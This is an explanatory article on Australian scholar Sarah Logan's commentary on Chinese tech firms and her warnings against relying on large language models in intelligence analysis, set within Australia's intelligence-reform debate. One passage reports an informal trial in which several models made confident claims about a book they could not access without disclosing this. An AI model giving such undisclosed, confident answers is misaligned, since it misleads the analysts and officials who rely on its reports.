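# Sarah Logan on technology, intelligence and AI in Australian policy debate

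## What has Sarah Logan written for The Interpreter and The Strategist?

Sarah Logan is an international relations scholar at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. She studies how technology, especially the internet, changes the power of states. Before she became an academic, she worked for the Australian government, including in its lead intelligence assessment agency. She has since warned in her academic writing that intelligence analysis should not rely on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. Her commentary for general readers is older, dating from 2015 to 2018, and covers Chinese internet companies and internet regulation in Asia. Every piece with a known outlet appeared in The Interpreter, the daily online magazine on international affairs published by the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank.

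The Strategist is the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence and security think tank. ASPI was founded in 2001, and its core aim is to supply the Australian Government with fresh ideas on defence, security and strategic policy, according to *Securing Australia*, a collection of Strategist articles on counter-terrorism (Coyne and Ciuffetelli 2026). Logan appears never to have written for the site. A May 2026 copy of its author index lists no one named Logan, though an index can miss a guest author.

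### Career

According to her Lowy Institute biography, Logan worked as a researcher for the Office of National Assessments (ONA) and in the Australian Parliament before entering academia. ONA is now the Office of National Intelligence (ONI). It leads the National Intelligence Community (NIC), the ten Australian agencies that collect, assess or use intelligence.

In her ANU doctoral thesis, *Hold your friends close*, Logan (2014) asked why the United States and Britain had both adopted counter-radicalisation to fight terrorism. Counter-radicalisation is the attempt to keep citizens from taking up extremist ideas. She concluded that both governments saw homegrown extremism inspired by Al-Qaeda as a new kind of threat, because the citizens behind it rejected the state as the anchor of political life. The policies therefore became an argument about who belongs to the political community, and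 she found that in both countries they considerably narrowed the informal side of citizenship, which concerns ideas and values. Oxford University Press published the book based on the thesis, also titled *Hold your friends close* (Logan 2023).

Her work on the internet probably goes back further. Logan (2012), in *Rausim! Digital Politics in Papua New Guinea*, an ANU discussion paper, examined how social media helped organise protests in Port Moresby over Easter that year. This is very likely the same Logan, since ANU lists a 2018 article by her and M. Forsyth on telecommunications and human rights in Papua New Guinea. According to a summary in Devpolicy's *Can social media transform Papua New Guinea?*, she cautioned that few people there used social media and that political apathy limited what it could do.

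By 2015 she was Digital Politics Research Fellow at ANU. She then became a postdoctoral fellow in the law faculty of the University of New South Wales (UNSW). In 2019 she joined the Department of International Relations at ANU, where she has led research projects on big data in national security and on AI in Asia and the Pacific.

### The Great Cannon article

Logan's one known full-length article for The Interpreter, "Beijing's Great Cannon exposes vulnerable Chinese tech firms", appeared on 4 May 2015. It concerns an attack that began on 16 March, when GreatFire.org, a group that helps people in China reach blocked websites, noticed a flood of requests hitting servers it rented. Ten days later a similar flood hit two of the group's pages on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In this kind of attack, called distributed denial-of-service, so many machines request a page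 at once that the server can no longer respond to anyone.

In *China's Great Cannon* (2015), researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and their colleagues traced the flood to a previously unknown tool at the edge of the Chinese internet, which they named the Great Cannon. It is separate from the Great Firewall, which China uses to filter its citizens' access to foreign sites. The Firewall sits beside the line and reads passing traffic. When it detects a banned term, it sends forged messages that make both ends close the connection, but it cannot stop data already on its way. The Great Cannon sits in the line itself, so its operator can remove a message and replace it with another.

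In March 2015 the operator aimed the Cannon at traffic to Baidu, China's largest search company. Many websites, some of them outside China, carry Baidu's advertisements or visitor-counting scripts, which a visitor's browser fetches from Baidu's servers without the visitor noticing. The Cannon intercepted about 1.75 per cent of these requests before they reached Baidu and sent back a malicious script that made the visitor's browser flood GreatFire and GitHub with requests. Citizen Lab sampled requests from twenty hours of GreatFire's server logs. They came from 13,183 internet addresses, two thirds of them in Taiwan and Hong Kong and almost none in mainland China. The 25 web domains that sent the most traffic all belonged to Baidu or used its services.

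The researchers attributed the Cannon to the Chinese government. They found it at the same point as the Firewall on two Chinese providers' networks, and forged data from the Cannon and the Firewall shared a numbering quirk, which suggested common code. The target also pointed to the government, because China's internet regulator had called GreatFire a foreign anti-Chinese organisation. This evidence is circumstantial but strong, since it is hard to see who but a government could install equipment beside the Firewall on two companies' networks. Baidu denied any part in the attack and said its security was intact.

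Logan took this as a warning for Chinese internet companies with customers abroad. She writes that censorship inside China does not surprise analysts, but a tool that attacks sites outside the Great Firewall raises the question of how far Beijing intends to control sensitive material elsewhere. She calls the Cannon roughly equivalent to QUANTUM, a US National Security Agency (NSA) system for tampering with internet traffic. Citizen Lab was more careful, saying that a simple configuration change would let the Cannon deliver malware to chosen individuals, as QUANTUM does, but that nobody had yet observed such a use.

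Logan then turns to the companies. Tencent and Baidu operated in more than 20 countries between them, and Alibaba also had global ambitions. Critics had accused Tencent of censoring users of its WeChat app outside China, and Baidu of installing spyware on computers in Japan and Vietnam and blocking sensitive search terms in Brazil. Logan adds that nobody had proven these allegations "in any systematic way". The companies are publicly listed, and they were expanding without the visible state loans that had helped the equipment makers Huawei and ZTE.

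She offers a motive instead of proof. The Chinese state decides who may do business in China, so a company that wants to stay in that market has good reason not to offend officials, even when it operates elsewhere. She says foreign companies face the same pressure, and points out that Microsoft, Apple and LinkedIn had all been accused of censoring their products in China, and Microsoft's search engine Bing of censoring results for users outside the country.

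Beijing praised its internet companies as national champions and counted on their success to give it influence abroad. President Xi opened Baidu's offices in Brazil in 2014. The companies' ties to the state protect them at home but may put off foreign customers. Logan ends with the wider dispute between states. The United States and Australia had kept Huawei and ZTE out of government contracts in 2012, and China had dropped Cisco, Apple and McAfee from a procurement list after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance.

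The article is weakest where it links the attack to the motive. By every account, the Cannon's operator used Baidu's traffic without Baidu's knowledge, so the episode doesn't show a company complying with Beijing. A company can in principle decline to censor its foreign users, but it has much less control over what the state does to its unencrypted traffic at the border, where encryption is the main defence. Logan's conclusion about reputation still holds, and is perhaps stronger, since a foreign customer has reason to worry in either case. However, her claim that companies will cooperate abroad has to rest on the market argument alone.

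Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had commented on the same report a few weeks earlier in *The Great Cannon and the Globalization of Chinese Internet Companies*. He too thought that Baidu had not known and that its reputation could suffer anyway, and he compared its position to Google's and Yahoo's after the NSA exploited their infrastructure. Logan expects the home market to keep Chinese companies compliant with the government, but Segal suggests that their attitude may change once they have customers in many countries and come to think of themselves as global, as American and European companies did before them. The Chinese technology managers he interviewed in the 1990s did not regard the government as an opponent; they wanted its capital and attention.

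The disagreement depends largely on where the money comes from. In 2015, most of Baidu's revenue still depended on China, which supported Logan's view. She cited the company's annual report on this point in a longer study published the next month.

### Baidu in Vietnam and Thailand

That study, by Logan (2015), in *The Geopolitics of Tech*, expands on one sentence in the Interpreter article, where she says a consumer backlash had forced Baidu out of Vietnam. Baidu entered the country in 2011 and had largely withdrawn by mid-2014. The market had seemed to suit it because Vietnam was a one-party state with its own interest in controlling information, traded heavily with China, and had a fast-growing online population.

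To find out what went wrong, Logan collected every report from 2012 with the word "Baidu" in it from eleven Vietnamese news outlets. There were 23, of which 18 were mainly about the company and 15 were hostile. All 15 appeared between late June and late August, around the launch of Baidu's social network and at a time of public anger over Chinese moves in the South China Sea. The reports made three charges, and she checked each of them:

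- Baidu had broken the rules on registering its social network and used servers abroad to escape Vietnamese control. A technology lawyer told her that no rule in 2012 required a local server, and the company seems to have done more than the law asked.
- The network allowed discussion of disputed islands only under their Chinese names. The reporter behind the story could not produce a screenshot of the Chinese names getting through, and later said that the site blocked both.
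- Baidu's music player installed spyware. It installed irritating advertising software. A senior member of the Vietnam Hackers Association, whose members the newspapers had quoted as experts, admitted to her that the evidence was "not real evidence" and that the group had wanted Baidu gone.

Logan concludes that the company itself is "bordered", meaning that foreign users associate it with the Chinese state whatever it actually does. She had also searched Chinese loan documents and Baidu's financial filings for evidence of state support and found none, and she based her remark in the article about expansion without state money on that search.

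Logan is more cautious in the study than in the article. She writes in the study that a content analysis cannot show why Baidu failed, and she lists other possible causes, including Google's hold on the market, weak local staffing, too little advertising and a government with ties to a domestic competitor. The article's phrase "forced that company out" is stronger than this evidence supports. In the article she also calls it unlikely that Baidu censored discussion of the South China Sea, but in the study she says the network probably blocked the subject, under any name, to avoid controversy. Blocking every name would not mean taking China's side in the naming dispute, but it would still be censorship outside China, which fits her argument about caution well.

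Three years later, Logan wrote about Baidu again in *Chinese tech abroad: Baidu in Thailand* (2018), which appears in ANU's list of her publications. She wrote it with B. Molloy and G. Smith for the Internet Policy Observatory, the University of Pennsylvania programme that had funded the Vietnam research. Thailand is a natural comparison because it has no claim to the islands that China and Vietnam dispute.

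### The Digital Asia links

The rest of Logan's known work for The Interpreter is in the series "Digital Asia links". Danielle Cave compiled the column in 2015 and 2016, and Logan's name appears on it from 2017. Each instalment lists recent news items from around the region, with a sentence or two of explanation and a link to the original story for each.

The 17 November 2017 instalment of the Lowy Institute's *Digital Asia links* has eleven items. One describes draft Indonesian regulations that would require foreign internet companies to have a local presence, filter content, connect to the national payment gateway and give the government access to their data. Another reports that Vietnam's Minister of Public Security had defended a cybersecurity bill that would probably force foreign companies to store Vietnamese data in Vietnam. A third reports that Indonesia planned to start blocking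 content automatically in January and had threatened that week to block WhatsApp over explicit animated images. The instalment also includes lighter material, such as a Chinese farmer's video of his neighbour's ducks.

At least two more instalments followed in 2018. The UNSW Allens Hub, the technology law centre to which Logan then belonged, advertised one on 27 February about camping in internet cafes and Chinese sensitivity about Winnie the Pooh (*Digital Asia links*, 2018). It later listed another, "5G Dreaming". It also listed a piece by her called "Zucker Punched", apparently about Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg, without naming the outlet. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, has an author profile for her from the same period with no articles under it.

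The Hub announced these pieces as commentary, but the columns fit that description only loosely. In the November list, Logan explains what a bill or regulation would do, but she does not say whether Vietnam should keep data within the country or whether Indonesia should filter content. None of the eleven items concerns Australia or mentions artificial intelligence. Data storage and content rules come up more than once, but that may reflect that month's news as much as her own concerns.

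## Why does Logan warn against large language models in intelligence analysis?

Logan turned to the subject of AI several years after her last known column for The Interpreter. In 2024 the Australian Journal of International Affairs published her nine-page article "Tell me what you don't know", and on 15 October that year she presented the same argument at an ANU seminar. This section relies on two short summaries of her argument, one in her seminar abstract, *Tell Me What You Don't Know* (2024), and the other in a paragraph of the introduction to the journal's special issue, Erskine and Miller's *AI and the Decision to Go to War*. The issue comes from a project funded by the Australian Department of Defence and led by Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics at ANU.

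Logan expects agencies to use AI more in intelligence analysis, the work of turning raw reports into judgements a government can act on. She has "grave concerns" about relying on LLMs for this, above all when those judgements inform a resort-to-force decision, a state's decision whether to go to war or otherwise use armed force. Erskine and Miller (2026) point out in *Computer says, "war"* that AI already contributes to such decisions indirectly, through the collection and analysis of intelligence.

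### The two scarcities

Logan argues that intelligence analysis inherently suffers from information scarcity and epistemic scarcity, which she calls "twin informational pathologies", and that LLMs would make both worse.

Neither summary defines information scarcity or epistemic scarcity. Erskine and Miller come closest when they describe the AI tools in Logan's account as flawed providers of information and curators of selective knowledge. If these descriptions correspond to her two terms, information scarcity means that an analyst lacks facts, and epistemic scarcity means that the analyst can know little from the facts at hand. This is an inference, and her article may distinguish the terms differently.

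The title fits that reading. It appears to echo Colin Powell's instruction to his intelligence officers to tell him what they knew, then what they didn't know, and only then what they thought. An analyst who follows this rule reports the evidence and any gaps in it.

### Why models could make them worse

Erskine and Miller report that Logan attributes the problem with using large language models in intelligence analysis to the limited supply of training data. This would matter because a model can write as fluently about what a country's leaders privately intend, on which very little text exists, as about its published defence policy, on which there is plenty. Logan also notes that Western governments such as Australia's face tighter constraints on getting training data than authoritarian ones such as China's and Russia's.

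In the abstract, Logan traces the risk to the international information landscape, especially two changes in it. The first is the rise of private actors in data markets. This probably matters because companies now hold much of the data a government would want, and a democratic government has to buy it or find a legal power to demand it. Logan argued in 2015 that Chinese internet companies have good reason not to offend officials, which suggests why she would think Beijing is better placed to get such data.

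Events since early 2024 have weakened this part of the argument, at least for the United States. Erskine and Miller argue that American technology companies overwhelmingly determine the world's AI capacity, and they note that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all agreed in late 2024 to supply their models for defence and national security. The US government can therefore get very good models, but it does not control the data behind them, since the company chose the training text and may treat that choice as a trade secret. Small Wars Journal (2026) also warns that when a handful of large contractors hold most of an intelligence service's analytical capability, each becomes a single point of failure and an opening for deliberate manipulation.

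The second change came in intelligence after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Logan had already written about this in *The needle and the damage done* (2017), an article in *Big Data and Society* on state surveillance after Edward Snowden's disclosures. She had presented an earlier version at a UNSW workshop in December 2015. *Data, Analytics, Values, and Models* (Clarke, 2015), a commentary written for that workshop, summarised her subject as the "hysteria" in the national security community about gathering and exploiting vast amounts of data after the attacks.

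She examines two metaphors for this surveillance. Defenders of mass collection said that an agency needs the haystack to find the needle. Critics compared it to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any cell without the prisoners knowing when. The two camps disagreed about whether mass surveillance was good, but both metaphors imply that a state which watches more will know more and so have more power. Logan argues that this assumption is flawed because it leaves out the anxiety that mass surveillance creates in the state itself, and because the nature of big data complicates the power that people attribute to such states. One possible source of this anxiety is that, after an attack, an agency that stores everything will usually turn out to have held some record that pointed to it.

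The article is not about LLMs, but Logan's later warning about them depends on one of its premises. If collecting more text did not bring a matching gain in knowledge, using an LLM to read all of it faster may not either.

Logan's view is compatible with that of the intelligence scholar Robert Dover, though the two seem at first to conflict. Dover writes in *The impact of large language models on intelligence* that information science used to deal with making meaning from scarce data, and that its problem is now abundance. An agency can have plenty of text but little evidence on the question it cares about. It may hold millions of intercepted messages and none from the meeting where a foreign government decided whether to attack.

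### An example with numbers

A small calculation, invented for illustration and not taken from Logan, shows how extra text can create false confidence. An analyst puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent. A report then arrives of a kind that is three times likelier to appear if an attack is coming than if it is not. To update the estimate, the analyst converts it to odds and multiplies by three:

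- Before the report, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25.
- After one report, they are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or 43 per cent.
- After three independent reports, they are 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, which is 87 per cent.

The last line holds only if the reports are independent. If an embassy, an allied service and a newspaper all heard the story from the same official, the second and third reports add nothing, and the probability is still 43 per cent. A government might well act differently at 87 per cent than at 43.

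Deception makes things worse. If an adversary would plant the report whether or not it meant to attack, the report is equally likely in both cases. The multiplier is then one, and the estimate should stay at 20 per cent no matter how many copies arrive.

The absence of a report is also evidence, but only if the agency was looking. If a certain troop movement happens before 60 per cent of attacks and in 20 per cent of other cases, seeing it would again triple the odds of an attack. If the agency is watching the right roads and sees nothing, the odds halve (40 per cent divided by 80 per cent), and the chance of an attack drops from 20 per cent to 11 per cent. If it can't watch those roads, the estimate stays at 20 per cent.

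Human analysts make all of these mistakes too. The particular danger with an LLM is that its summary may leave out the details on which the arithmetic depends. Three reports in different words look like corroboration even if they share a source, and a file of reports does not normally record which roads nobody was watching. An agency could reduce the problem by recording where each report came from and what its collectors were able to see, and giving the model those records. The error in the example comes from losing information about sources, which an LLM may make more likely but not inevitable.

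### A practitioner's version

Debora Pfaff, who teaches at the US National Intelligence University, raises a similar concern in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, Studies in Intelligence. She argues that earlier technology mostly changed what went into analysis by supplying more data faster. Generative AI also suggests hypotheses and builds narratives, so it can shape how analysts frame a problem before they have weighed any evidence.

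Pfaff expects analysts to give AI-written assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and to encounter many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong. Under time pressure, an analyst may accept the text uncritically. She also thinks AI could push analysts towards mainstream interpretations and reduce the exchanges with mentors through which junior staff learn judgement. Logan, as the summaries present her concern, worries about the material a model has to work from, while Pfaff is more concerned with how its fluent answers affect the reader. Pfaff does not object to using AI for translation or for filtering large collections.

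Pfaff gives no data on how often any of this happens to working analysts, so her article is little more than an informed warning. Part of it is also out of date. She writes that AI cannot think, and cites as support LLMs' own responses that they cannot generate new knowledge. A model's description of itself is poor evidence, and models have now solved important open problems in mathematics. Her practical concern still holds, because a capable system can be wrong in a persuasive way.

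Logan ended her seminar with recommendations on these risks, but the abstract does not list them. Pfaff recommends that agencies mark which parts of a product came from AI and record the prompts, require dissent and alternative analysis, use several models together with human judgement, train analysts in the limits of AI, and keep audit logs so they can review mistakes. Using several models helps only if they fail in different ways. If they were all trained on much the same text, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

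### Objections

Some systems now use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a set of documents before answering and cite what they find. The citations matter because US intelligence standards require analysts to make their judgements traceable to underlying sources. *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force paper from Air University, describes such systems as exceptionally good at quick overviews of long documents, but leaves open how to verify that they comply with the standards.

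Citations remove much of the risk of pure invention, because a reader can open the document and check. They don't show whether the document is true or whether three cited documents share an origin, and they don't necessarily show what the system failed to find. In *Doctor Fry's Test*, an informal trial posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, several models made confident statements about a book they had no access to, and none of them disclosed this. A single trial can't establish how common this failure is, but Logan's title describes the same failure. Developers could address it directly by making a system list the searches that returned nothing.

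Another answer to Logan is to run the model on classified material inside an agency's own network. This addresses her point about limited data better than any other proposal, because the model can draw on reports that were not in its training text. But secret reports are also scarce, and they cover the places where an agency happened to have a source or a sensor. Foreign governments also have far more reason to plant false material in these reports than on an ordinary website. Dover considers even the most sophisticated systems highly vulnerable to manipulation by adversaries. Access to secrets would therefore ease the shortage of information, but the analyst would still have the harder job of judging its value.

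Human checking is the usual safeguard, and there is a good argument for it. According to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, a model that takes in raw data and updates predictions leaves the analyst more time to question the quality and biases of sources, which is the work the example above requires. Small Wars Journal reports that the US intelligence services collect far more than they have people to analyse, and that even a hiring surge would barely reduce the backlog. Without a model, much of this material would go unread.

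People tend to accept what a computer tells them, which is known as automation bias. Erskine and Miller expect this bias to grow stronger as users come to see AI systems as humanlike. Even an alert reviewer cannot discover that a summary's sources overlap by reading only the summary. Human review can work if the reviewer has the original reports and enough time to trace them, but agencies will be tempted to use the time that AI saves to produce more reports.

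Logan has since become somewhat more hopeful about checking a system that nobody fully understands. Her later seminar paper, *Certainty and algorithmic accountability in the decision to go to war* (2026), notes that bureaucracies hold decision-makers to account through documents such as records of meetings, which AI does not produce. It then turns to the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, whose judges had to reach findings without absolute certainty. The judges were not experts in DNA analysis, but they could compare it with other evidence and hear rival experts challenge it. The same approach would suit an AI assessment, provided that the corroborating evidence is independent of it. The tribunal also accepted American satellite images although the US government refused to explain how it had obtained them. Logan treats this as a warning because an outside party had prevented part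 of the evidence from being challenged, as a company could by keeping its model's workings secret.

### What the forecasting results show

The forecasting results of 2026 have largely settled that LLMs can make sound judgements about world events, though it was still reasonable to doubt this in 2024. "Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future" (AFP, October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. These systems are usually ordinary frontier models run inside a program. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that the program uses prompts and tools to guide the models through a long research process.

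A separate comparison set ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals finished ahead by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so adding more bots did not by itself improve the forecast.

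These results count against the more sweeping criticisms of LLMs, such as Erskine and Miller's claim that these systems always make things up and that their output sometimes happens to match reality. A system that matched reality only by accident would not tie with professionals on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had argued that they could not compete. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the scores support his view.

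It is much less clear how far the success carries over to intelligence. A forecasting contest needs questions that the organisers can settle publicly, and public evidence tends to exist on such questions. The contestants can all search the same news, and few governments would bother to deceive them. Intelligence agencies often need answers to questions on which there is little public evidence and the other side is trying to mislead them. A good score in a contest shows that a model can weigh evidence well when it has some, but not that it will recognise a planted report or notice that a crucial source has stopped reporting.

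The form of the question may also matter. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions, but says researchers still have to learn how its performance declines on other kinds. His first example is the conditional forecast, an estimate of how one event would change the chances of another. Much of what a government wants to know before it uses force has this form, such as whether an adversary will back down if the government sends ships.

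The same gap in the evidence limits Logan's argument. Human analysts also struggle with deception and thin evidence, and contests on public questions cannot show that they would do better than a model. Her claim that LLMs would make matters worse depends on how analysts perform with and without them. An agency could test this on old classified cases whose outcomes it now knows. It could add some copied and some false reports to each file, then give the files to analysts working alone, to models, and to analysts using models. It should score both the final probability and whether each group detected the copies.

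## How does her warning compare with Australia's debate on intelligence reform?

Logan's documented links to policy are three research projects. ANU lists her as principal investigator on two of them. The first, from September 2018 to June 2019, sought legal and policy principles for using big data in defence, national security and law enforcement. The second, "AI for Social Good", from April 2022 to July 2023, dealt with government frameworks in Asia and the Pacific.

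The third is Erskine's Defence-funded project on resort-to-force decisions, which ran from 2022 to 2025 and brought Logan's argument before officials. In July 2024 the researchers held a one-day roundtable at ANU on their draft recommendations. Nine delegates commented on the drafts: five from Defence, two from Foreign Affairs and Trade, and one each from Industry and Home Affairs. None came from ONI. Erskine's August 2025 report, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, collected the final policy briefs, each under its own researcher's name.

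### Logan's recommendations

Logan's brief, "LLMs in Intelligence Analysis", explains how LLMs would worsen both of her scarcities. They would worsen information scarcity because companies dominate the collection of training data and have little commercial reason to cooperate with intelligence agencies. An agency therefore cannot easily build its own model, or check whether a vendor's data is credible and safe from outside interference. Epistemic scarcity would persist even if an agency got all the data it wanted, because much of that data comes only from online sources and is mostly in English. Logan thinks this limits a model's ability to give truthful judgements for a decision about war. Both problems arise earlier than copied or planted reports do, since a model could be flawed before an agency gave it any documents.

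She makes five recommendations:

- The government should decide whether agencies will buy LLMs, build them or do both, and use that decision to guide policy on limiting their weaknesses.
- The whole sector should have common procurement guidelines and oversight for generative AI used in decision-making.
- Australia should regulate data markets, and its own access to them, through its alliances.
- National security agencies should join the government's wider discussions on AI safety instead of receiving wholesale exemptions.
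- Agencies should discuss the accuracy of AI tools across the sector, including the limits of language and sourcing, and perhaps test tools in a sandbox, a closed trial environment, before buying them.

None of these would keep LLMs out of intelligence work. Logan's "grave concerns" lead her to conditions on how agencies buy and use them.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, offers a practical answer to Logan's complaint about vendors. In her own brief for the project, she suggests that Defence write contracts that give it a clear view of a supplier's data sets, training processes and system limitations. This could work well with a local contractor, but the largest American developers might refuse because Australia is a small customer.

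### The official reviews

Logan's last recommendation responds to an inquiry by Christopher Jessup, then Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, the official who oversees the conduct of the intelligence agencies. For *Preliminary Inquiry*, Jessup (2024) questioned six agencies about AI between January and April 2024 and found no concerns about legality, propriety or human rights. The agencies mainly used AI to support human analysts. None used it to make decisions autonomously, though a few wanted to explore more autonomous systems. Jessup considered biased data the most prominent risk and also warned about automation bias.

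Logan acknowledges the agencies' attention to ethics, but argues that ethical use must include "well-informed, sceptical use". This is a fair criticism of the inquiry's scope, because Jessup asked whether agencies used AI lawfully and properly, and a system can pass that test and still be wrong about whether a neighbour is preparing to invade. He did find agencies checking training data for bias, which is possible for models they train themselves but much harder for a commercial LLM whose developer keeps the data private.

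Jessup and Logan also have different reasons for wanting agencies to take part in discussions about general AI rules. He worries that rules written for services to citizens could hinder lawful covert work, and he wants agencies to help shape them to prevent this. She wants agencies to take part because they could learn from the discussions. She accepts that the final guidelines might not apply to national security, which brings her closer to his position.

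The larger inquiry was the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *2024 Independent Intelligence Review* (2025), written by two former senior officials, Heather Smith and Richard Maude. They recommended that the NIC adopt common governance principles for AI and that each agency write its own framework. They also recommended that agencies consider naming a senior executive to support AI's development and deployment, and that all senior executives take training in its uses and risks. To make data easier to share, they wanted agencies to catalogue what they hold and plan their move to the Top Secret Cloud, a classified computing system the government announced in July 2024. They also proposed a legal review of the agencies' use of AI and a panel of technical advisers for the bodies that oversee the agencies.

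Smith and Maude wanted these measures to encourage AI as well as control it. They wrote that discouraging agencies from adopting it would be a serious mistake for Australia. Their common principles resemble the sector-wide guidelines Logan calls for. However, in their published recommendations they do not address the training data behind purchased models or ask agencies to measure how accurate their tools are. Cataloguing helps an agency find data it already has, but Logan is worried about data the agency cannot get or inspect.

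Miah Hammond-Errey, a technology and security specialist who also wrote a brief for Erskine's project, assessed the review in The Strategist's *AI is reshaping security, and the intelligence review sets good direction*. She thought the recommendations were sensible and mostly incremental, and hoped the training would produce leaders who could adopt AI while thinking critically about its risks. She was surprised that the review had so little on how technology could improve the link between intelligence and policy. She also noted that it "didn't feature" the question of what it means to know something, which she considers fundamental to both AI and intelligence. Her point is close to Logan's concern about epistemic scarcity, though Hammond-Errey does not develop it.

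In the ANU National Security College podcast *Is Australia prepared?* (2025), Logan said some of the measures could have been quicker but did not see this as a serious problem. On the same podcast, Chris Taylor of ASPI called for more urgency and proposed a standing AI task force to keep agency leaders and ministers focused on the subject.

The public cannot tell how much of the AI advice the government accepted. Inside Government (2025) reported that ONI would receive $44.6 million over four years to begin work on key priorities, but that the response to specific recommendations would stay classified.

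### Too much information or too little?

Most other contributors to the debate start from the problem of too much information. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, made the optimistic case with ASPI after workshops in Canberra and Washington. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) presents AI as a way to help analysts overwhelmed by data. An analyst who collates evidence by hand may miss the item that contradicts the main argument, while a model can hold far more evidence at once. The report predicted that LLMs over the next three years would far surpass those of 2024 and deliver well-reasoned assessments at scale, so it urged managers to plan for the later systems. The 2026 forecasting results support the prediction about reasoning. At the time, some managers had banned or severely limited generative AI, and the report called their concerns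 about its technical limits well founded "at present".

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, described a similar problem in an interview reported in The Strategist's *Artificial intelligence and the future of espionage* (2025). She says analysts have gone from too little information to too much within a generation. *Lost in translation* (2026), published in the Lowy Institute's The Interpreter, gives figures for the volume of material from China. The state news agency Xinhua publishes about 15,000 articles a day in 11 languages, and the foreign ministry gave 230 press briefings in 2024. The article accepts that analysts need AI to sort this much material.

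Logan can accept all of this and still object, because the others are concerned with how many documents reach an agency, while her concern is the text a model was trained on. If that text was mostly English, giving the model more Chinese documents to analyse would not correct the imbalance.

It is less certain that the imbalance does much harm. A small share of a huge collection can still be a lot of Chinese text, and the percentage alone does not show how well a model reads the language. *Lost in translation* gives the example of a stock phrase translated as "both sides should meet each other halfway". It sounds like an offer to share responsibility, but when Beijing used it repeatedly during its diplomatic freeze with Australia from 2020 to 2022, it meant that Canberra should correct its behaviour. The article says AI triage misses this meaning but reports no test. A current model might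 well explain the phrase if asked, but an analyst who reads only a smooth English summary has no reason to ask.

Logan and Neuberger agree that authoritarian states have an advantage in data. Logan attributes it to their power to make private companies hand over online data. Neuberger believes democracies can still compete if they innovate responsibly, and cites police in Las Vegas who fly drones to crime scenes with the cameras tilted upwards to avoid filming people on the way. The example shows that a privacy safeguard can work, but it does not help an agency that needs data from an unwilling company, which is the difficulty Logan describes.

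### Who checks the output?

Everyone in this debate wants people to review what AI produces. Smith and Maude call human involvement essential but concede that it may not be enough to overcome bias in the data or the algorithm. *Lost in translation* more specifically calls for reviewers who can read the original.

The article cites Sabine Mokry's comparison of 91 Chinese foreign policy statements with their English translations. Where the two versions differed in substance, the Chinese one signalled more "illegitimate ambitions" 70 per cent of the time. An analyst who works only from the English would therefore tend to underestimate what Beijing wants. A second analyst would not help if both relied on the same tools and English text, which the article calls "cognitive monoculture".

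Australia has few people who could catch such errors. In 2015 fewer than 400 students without a Chinese family background took Chinese in their final year of school, and security vetting makes it harder to recruit from Chinese and Taiwanese communities. More teaching would take years to help. In the meantime, agencies could have a model compare the two versions of each statement and pass the differences to their Mandarin speakers, who would also need to check a sample of the pairs in which the model found no differences. Mokry's 91 statements would make a good first trial for Logan's proposed sandbox, because a researcher has already recorded where the versions differ.

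Several of Logan's colleagues in Erskine's project focus on the reviewers. Jenny Davis, a sociologist, wants subject specialists, such as senior intelligence officers, to make the decisions, and considers people with mainly technical skills inadequate for this. Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo wants Australia's defence planners to have a "challenge function" for questioning AI-enabled analysis. Erskine and Davis warn that an institution can build automation bias into its procedures by cutting the time for checks.

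The SCSP and ASPI report identifies analytic review, in which several people go over the same draft, as a stage with heavy "human redundancy" that could probably become more efficient. Whether this repetition is wasteful depends on how independent the reviewers are. Suppose each of three reviewers catches half of the errors in a draft. If they work independently from the original reports, only one error in eight gets past all three (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If they all read the same AI summary and miss the same things, half the errors remain and two of the reviewers add nothing. Agencies could safely cut only the second kind of review. Smith and Maude wanted more challenge to assessments, and recommended that ONI hold roundtables on selected ones and acknowledge differences of opinion among analysts.

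Logan adds a check on the AI tool itself. A reviewer may correct a false sentence but is unlikely to notice that a subject is missing because the model's training data barely covered it. Agencies can find such gaps by testing the model before they buy it, provided they repeat the tests whenever the vendor updates it.

### When officials query a model directly

Neuberger has proposed a chat system that would answer policymakers' questions by searching thousands of finished intelligence assessments and citing its sources. She limits the idea to existing work and leaves new analysis to analysts. Smith and Maude found that the usual way of supplying ministers with intelligence no longer keeps up, so there is demand for something like this.

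Taylor takes the idea further in *Australia's intelligence community can't meet the AI age with an analogue product* (The Strategist, 2026). He argues that intelligence will lose influence if it keeps arriving as conventional reports, because ministers and officials are learning from AI to expect quick answers suited to their needs. In one of his scenarios, they query intelligence holdings directly through a secure system, which produces new judgements that no analyst has reviewed. In another, AI tailors the form and content of intelligence to each reader.

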